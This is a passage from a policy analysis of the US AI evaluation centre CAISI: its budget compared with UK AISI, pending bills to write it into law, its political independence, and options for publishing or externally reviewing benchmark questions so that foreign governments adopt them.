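| Published evaluations | CAISI and UK AISI | Result | System cards, agreements to share findings | No known government decision based on one |

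## What would a government have to do and spend to get its benchmarks adopted?

CAISI has stopped publishing its findings, so foreign governments can't use them. Most American proposals for making the centre more influential start with its budget, and it does need more money. But earlier American tests spread abroad partly because outsiders could check the methods and the tester had no stake in the outcome. Those conditions cost very little to meet and mainly require politicians to give up some control.

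### What CAISI has now

For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and up to $10 million on expanding its AI work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. IFP puts CAISI's annual funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government computing. The loan covered 2025 and 2026, and the 2027 fiscal year began in October. Unless someone has replaced the loan, CAISI is back to $10 million a year, the figure the Associated Press gives.

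President Trump asked for $27 million for 2027, but Congress hasn't passed the spending bill. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) explains that a temporary law keeps federal spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) says the most likely next step is another temporary law, perhaps until February or March. CAISI will probably operate for much of the fiscal year on a budget that Congress set before models' cyber abilities jumped sharply in April 2026.

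### What the full job would cost

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to do a limited version of its job and $84 million to do all of it. With $26 million, it could run basic evaluations, write baseline standards and send a small team to international standards bodies. The table breaks down the $84 million. Each staff number is the amount divided by $350,000, IFP's figure for the full annual cost of one technical employee.

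| Work | Cost per year | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | $32.0 million | not given |
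| **Total** | **$84.0 million** | |

Standards and outreach make up 12 per cent of the total. About 29 people could attend many committee meetings, but they also have to brief agencies and deal with companies. They would have more influence at ISO if they brought tests that people already used, so the $24.6 million for writing tests probably matters more to CAISI's position abroad than the spending on standards and outreach.

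#### How long do tests last?

The estimate's weakest assumption is that evaluation suites "can run for many years before needing major updates". On that basis, CAISI could hire many engineers at the start and later move them to other work. But FrontierMath's hardest tier lasted 14 months, and CAISI replaced some of its benchmarks between May and July 2026.

Suppose a set of tests costs $5 million to write. That is $1 million a year if the tests last five years, but about $4.3 million a year if CAISI has to replace them every 14 months. The real difference should be smaller, because the software and simulated networks can outlast the tasks that run on them, and some tests stay useful after saturation. Still, CAISI should expect to keep most of its test writers permanently.

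#### Computing and pay

IFP sets computing at 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs, and contracts at 10 per cent. In a budget of $84 million, computing therefore gets

84 / 1.18 × 0.08 ≈ $5.7 million.

This could easily be too little, since agents in UK AISI's simulated network were still improving at ten times the original token limit. If CAISI needed ten times the computing for a fifth of its work, the bill would rise to about $16 million. Falling prices and any free access from developers would offset some of the increase.

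Pay is another problem. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most government employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times that limit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. IFP acknowledges that its flat rate is too low for senior technical staff, though too high for administrators.

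#### The British comparison

The Associated Press reports that CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, including the loan, and more than three times its staff. These comparisons imply a UK AISI budget of $80 million to $90 million, which supports IFP's figure of $84 million.

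IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year, about ten times the British evaluator's budget, if it gave its own evaluator the same share of government spending as Britain does. But federal spending, at about $7 trillion a year, is only about four times British public spending of about $1.7 trillion, which would put the figure at about $350 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of British spending. A test of whether a model can break into a power station costs about as much to write in a small country as in a large one, so the size of the government budget is a poor guide to what CAISI needs.

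Britain's extra spending seems to produce results. Transformer reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that nobody disclosed.

#### Where the money could come from

If Congress doesn't fund the increase, IFP suggests that NIST move money from its main research account, which has about $1.1 billion. Roughly 70 per cent of that is flexible, and raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9 per cent of the flexible part. This would be painful if Congress also cut NIST's budget, and a House spending bill from May would cut it by about $160 million, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026).

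IFP also supports the EPIC Act, which would create a non-profit NIST Foundation to collect money from companies and philanthropists. The foundation might pay for fellowships, but it would be a bad way to pay for tests, because a government evaluator that took money from the companies it tests would invite the same suspicion as Epoch AI did over FrontierMath.

### Writing CAISI into law

Executive branch officials created CAISI and could close it without a vote in Congress. Several bills would change this or give the testing to someone else.

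| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Establish the centre in law, inside NIST, with $20 million a year | House committee approved it in June |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Establish CAISI in law and create a standards coalition with allies | Introduced in the Senate in February |
| Great American AI Act | Establish CAISI in law with $100 million a year | Discussion draft, June |
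| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Have the Commerce Department license private organisations to verify developers' safety work | Introduced in the House in July |
| American AI Security Act | Require the NSA to review powerful models before release | Introduced in the House in November |

None of these bills appears to have become law by the start of December. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind several of them, hopes the House will approve this summer's AI legislation before the new Congress begins on 3 January. Bills that haven't passed both chambers by then will lapse, and Democrats will control both in the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic co-author, is already reworking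 the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without him.

H.R. 9363 has the broadest support, having passed the House Science Committee 29–0. It authorises $20 million, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a later spending bill. Obernolte thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the work would cost, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's sources blame a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million.

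#### Would the law protect it from political pressure?

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the centre to report to Congress every year on its budget, goals and staffing gaps. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The commerce secretary could hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. The section would expire after five years.

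Transformer argues that a law like this would help insulate CAISI from political influence. It would make the centre harder to abolish, but it wouldn't have stopped the White House from removing CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April, four days after he started. Under the bill, the commerce secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term and no limit on the grounds for dismissal, so this could happen again.

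The administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Transformer dates this to June, although two reports on Chinese models came out in July. The bill would allow the director to publish assessments but not require it. Congress could instead require CAISI to publish a summary of every test of a released model within, say, 60 days, and to explain anything it withheld to a congressional committee. A fixed term for the director would also help, but the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal, so a duty to publish is probably safer.

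The bill's rules on company secrets could skew CAISI's published results against Chinese models, even if its staff were perfectly fair. CAISI could not publish information from a developer without that developer's consent, which is reasonable, since developers would otherwise share less. But CAISI doesn't need a developer's help to test an open-weight model, and most of the leading ones are Chinese. It could therefore publish many faults in Chinese models and hardly any in American ones. To avoid this, every testing agreement could include the developer's consent to publish a short standard set of results once the model is on sale.

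The American AI Security Act would put the NSA in charge of the tests. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to submit models for a 30-day review, which the NSA could extend by another 30 days, and would usually have to follow its recommendations before release. This would solve the access problem, because developers couldn't refuse. But few foreign governments would adopt tests from the agency behind Dual_EC_DRBG, especially if the tests were classified.

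### Moving the testers elsewhere

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to set up a National AI Laboratory. It would be a federally funded research and development centre, run by a university or non-profit under a long-term government contract, as Caltech runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Such a laboratory can pay more than a government office and let researchers publish. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full version to a software institute with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year.

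Contractors have some protection from politics because the White House can't simply dismiss their employees. But the Commerce Department would choose the new laboratory's operator, set its tasks and fund it. The Federation itself reports concerns that the Energy Department has micromanaged its laboratories. The new laboratory would also advise on promoting American exports, so it would have the same conflict of interest as CAISI. Guaranteeing its right to publish by contract and giving the export work to a separate organisation would do more for its reputation abroad than changing its legal form. Setting up such a laboratory takes about 18 months, during which developers release roughly three generations of models.

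Others want to take CAISI out of NIST. H.R. 9363 would allow, but not require, a study of whether CAISI should become a separate agency within the Commerce Department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War (formerly Defense) instead. One of their reasons is that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding dangers in American products. The Energy Department also has supercomputers and nuclear expertise.

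Moving AI testing out of NIST looks like a mistake if the goal is influence abroad. NIST built its reputation over decades by measuring things without regulating anyone, and a new office would start without that reputation. Moving the testing to the Pentagon would be the worst option, because foreign governments would reasonably wonder what else the military wanted from the tests. The White House could influence the work in any of these departments. An independent agency might be free of that influence, but it would lack access to the other departments' staff and classified information until it had built its own links with them.

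### Publishing more, and creating demand

Taylor, CAISI's founder, wants it to publish some of its tests. A public tier of this kind could go further and include the following for every evaluation:

- what the test measures, and why CAISI chose it
- the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget
- the scores, with margins of error
- sample questions, and the number that auditors found to be faulty

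CAISI already has most of this on file when it finishes a test. A few editors could prepare it for publication at a tiny fraction of the cost of writing the tests. Publishing it would also let foreign evaluators criticise it, which is how AES won trust abroad. The main obstacle is that the White House would have to allow publication.

The government could also create demand by requiring federal agencies to buy only AI models that an accredited laboratory had tested, as it does with encryption modules under FIPS 140. The laboratories would charge developers, so part of the cost would move off CAISI's budget and the testing would depend less on Congress. But slow testing would leave agencies little time to buy a model while it was still its developer's newest. If a developer released a new model every six months and testing took four, agencies would have only two months to buy each one before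 its successor came out. A workable rule would need a quick first test and a lighter one for each update.

Purchasing rules can also make the tests political, as GSA's draft clause on "ideological content" might. Congress could limit required tests to subjects such as cyberattacks and data leaks, where other countries want much the same thing from a model.

The FRONTIER Act would create demand through regulation. A Commerce Department official would license and oversee independent verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Having several verifiers would make it harder for one official to suppress a finding, but the official could still pressure them by threatening their licences. The verifiers would also need a common method to make their results comparable.

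### Tests for soldiers and diplomats

*Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that several countries write benchmarks together for military and foreign-policy uses of AI. It presents them as a confidence-building measure, a step rivals take to reduce the risk of accidental war, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Experts from the interested states would test, for example, whether a model giving foreign-policy advice tends to recommend escalation, or whether an early-warning system works and has safeguards against an accidental launch.

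This proposal gives other countries a real part in writing the tests, as the chemical safety system did. It also covers a subject where even enemies share an interest, because nobody benefits from a false alarm about a missile attack. CSIS accepts that checking compliance would be hard. A state might hide a system that did badly, or refuse to take part because the results would reveal what its systems can do.

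A benchmark could also make a system look safer than it is. If an early-warning system raises no false alarms in 1,000 test cases, an evaluator can only be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A system that checks its sensors every hour makes 8,760 checks a year, so it could still raise up to about 26 false alarms a year. To show with the same confidence that it would raise fewer than one false alarm every ten years, the evaluator would need about 260,000 realistic cases with no false alarms. Foreign-policy advice is even harder to score, because diplomats from two countries may disagree about whether an answer is escalation or deterrence.

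CSIS's *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy* suggests common tests for alliances such as NATO, to help allied forces work together. It recommends that universities, think tanks and independent researchers help write them, so that no single institution controls the result. Allies could probably agree on these tests much sooner than rivals could, but tests NATO wrote to strengthen itself would not reassure China or Russia. CSIS also presents both proposals as ways for the United States to lead on international standards, and rivals will be less willing to join if joining looks like following the United States.

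### How much can a government publish?

Secrecy keeps benchmark questions out of training data and keeps hazardous details from people who might use them. A question that describes how to make a nerve agent remains dangerous even after every model can answer it, whereas a leaked mathematics question only makes scores less reliable.

| Approach | What outsiders can check | Keeps questions out of training data? | Protects hazardous detail? | Main weakness |
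|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open method, secret questions | Method and scoring | Mostly | Yes | Outsiders can't find faulty questions |
| Rotating questions | Old questions, in full | Yes, if replacements arrive in time | No | Permanent cost of new questions |
| Cleared foreign reviewers | Everything, through a few people | Yes, unless someone leaks | Yes, unless someone leaks | Convinces only those who trust the reviewers |

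Publishing the method but keeping the questions secret is the cheapest of these options, and it worked well for NIST in face recognition. But when the questions are difficult written ones, outsiders can't tell how many of the official answers are wrong.

Rotation deals with this for harmless subjects. Suppose CAISI has 600 secret questions and each year picks 200 at random, publishes them and writes 200 replacements. If outsiders find mistakes in 10 of the 200, they can estimate that between about 1 and 9 per cent of the other 400 are faulty. The choice has to be random, or CAISI could publish only its best work. CAISI could also release a digital fingerprint of each question before testing begins, which is a short code that anyone can calculate from the text and that changes if even one letter changes. When the question was published, readers could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody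 had rewritten it after seeing the scores.

CAISI can never publish questions about weapons, so rotation doesn't suit them. Instead, foreign experts with security clearance could read the questions at CAISI, choose their own sample, rerun part of the test and publish how many faults they found. H.R. 9363 would allow CAISI to share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries that US law treats as adversaries. British experts would be the easiest to start with, because American and British testers have already worked together on unreleased models.

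A British reviewer's approval would mean less to the Brazilian and Indian governments than to the Australian government, because Britain is a close ally of the United States. Adding a Brazilian and an Indian reviewer would reassure more governments, but each extra reviewer would increase the risk of a leak. If each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3 per cent with three reviewers and 18 per cent with twenty. A small panel from different regions, with at least one member from outside the American alliances, would be better than a large panel of close allies. CAISI would have to let the panel publish criticism without American approval, since a reviewer who could only confirm the result would add nothing.
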